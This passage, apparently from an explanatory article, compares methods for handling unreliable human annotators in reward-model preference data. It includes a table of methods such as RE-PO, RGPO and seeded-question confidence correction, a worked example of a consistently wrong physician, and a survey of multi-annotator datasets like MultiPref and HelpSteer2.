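|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | No | No | No |
| Flipping labels that ten reward models reject | No | No | No |
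| Predicting a mean and a spread | Yes | No | No |
| AI judge trained on vote shares | Yes | No | No |
| AI judge trained with the Brier reward | No | No | No |
| RE-PO | No | Yes | No |
| RGPO | Yes | Yes | No |
| SelectiveRM | No | No | No |
| Correcting confidence with seeded questions | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the last method can directly catch an expert who is consistently wrong and whom nobody contradicts, and only if the answer key covers the kinds of questions the expert gets wrong. Suppose a physician is right on 80% of seeded questions overall but always picks the wrong answer about one class of drugs. If the developer sets the physician's reliability to 80% in RE-PO, the model will still move toward complete certainty on those drugs, because 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) is highest when p is 1. A soft label of 0.8 would be safer because it stops the reward gap at 1.39, but it would still favor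 the wrong answer. The developer can reverse the preference only after seeded questions show that the physician is usually wrong about that class of drugs.

Few public datasets have even the first two ingredients, several labels per pair and annotator identities. MultiPref has four labels per pair and identifies its 227 annotators, but some of them labeled too few pairs for a stable reliability estimate. HelpSteer2 has three to five labels per pair but no identities, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone whose rating appeared in the same position in the list as one person. They found that rating habits differed by position, but this method can't show that a particular expert is unreliable. HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, which Fang and colleagues also used, provide several judgments per pair too, though in some such datasets the judges are AI models.

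Answer keys exist mainly in benchmarks. JudgeBench has verifiable answers in math, coding, reasoning and general knowledge, but it is a test for AI judges and doesn't record how a panel of identified experts judged each pair. So a developer who wants to correct the confidence of its own physicians or lawyers will probably have to write its own seeded questions.
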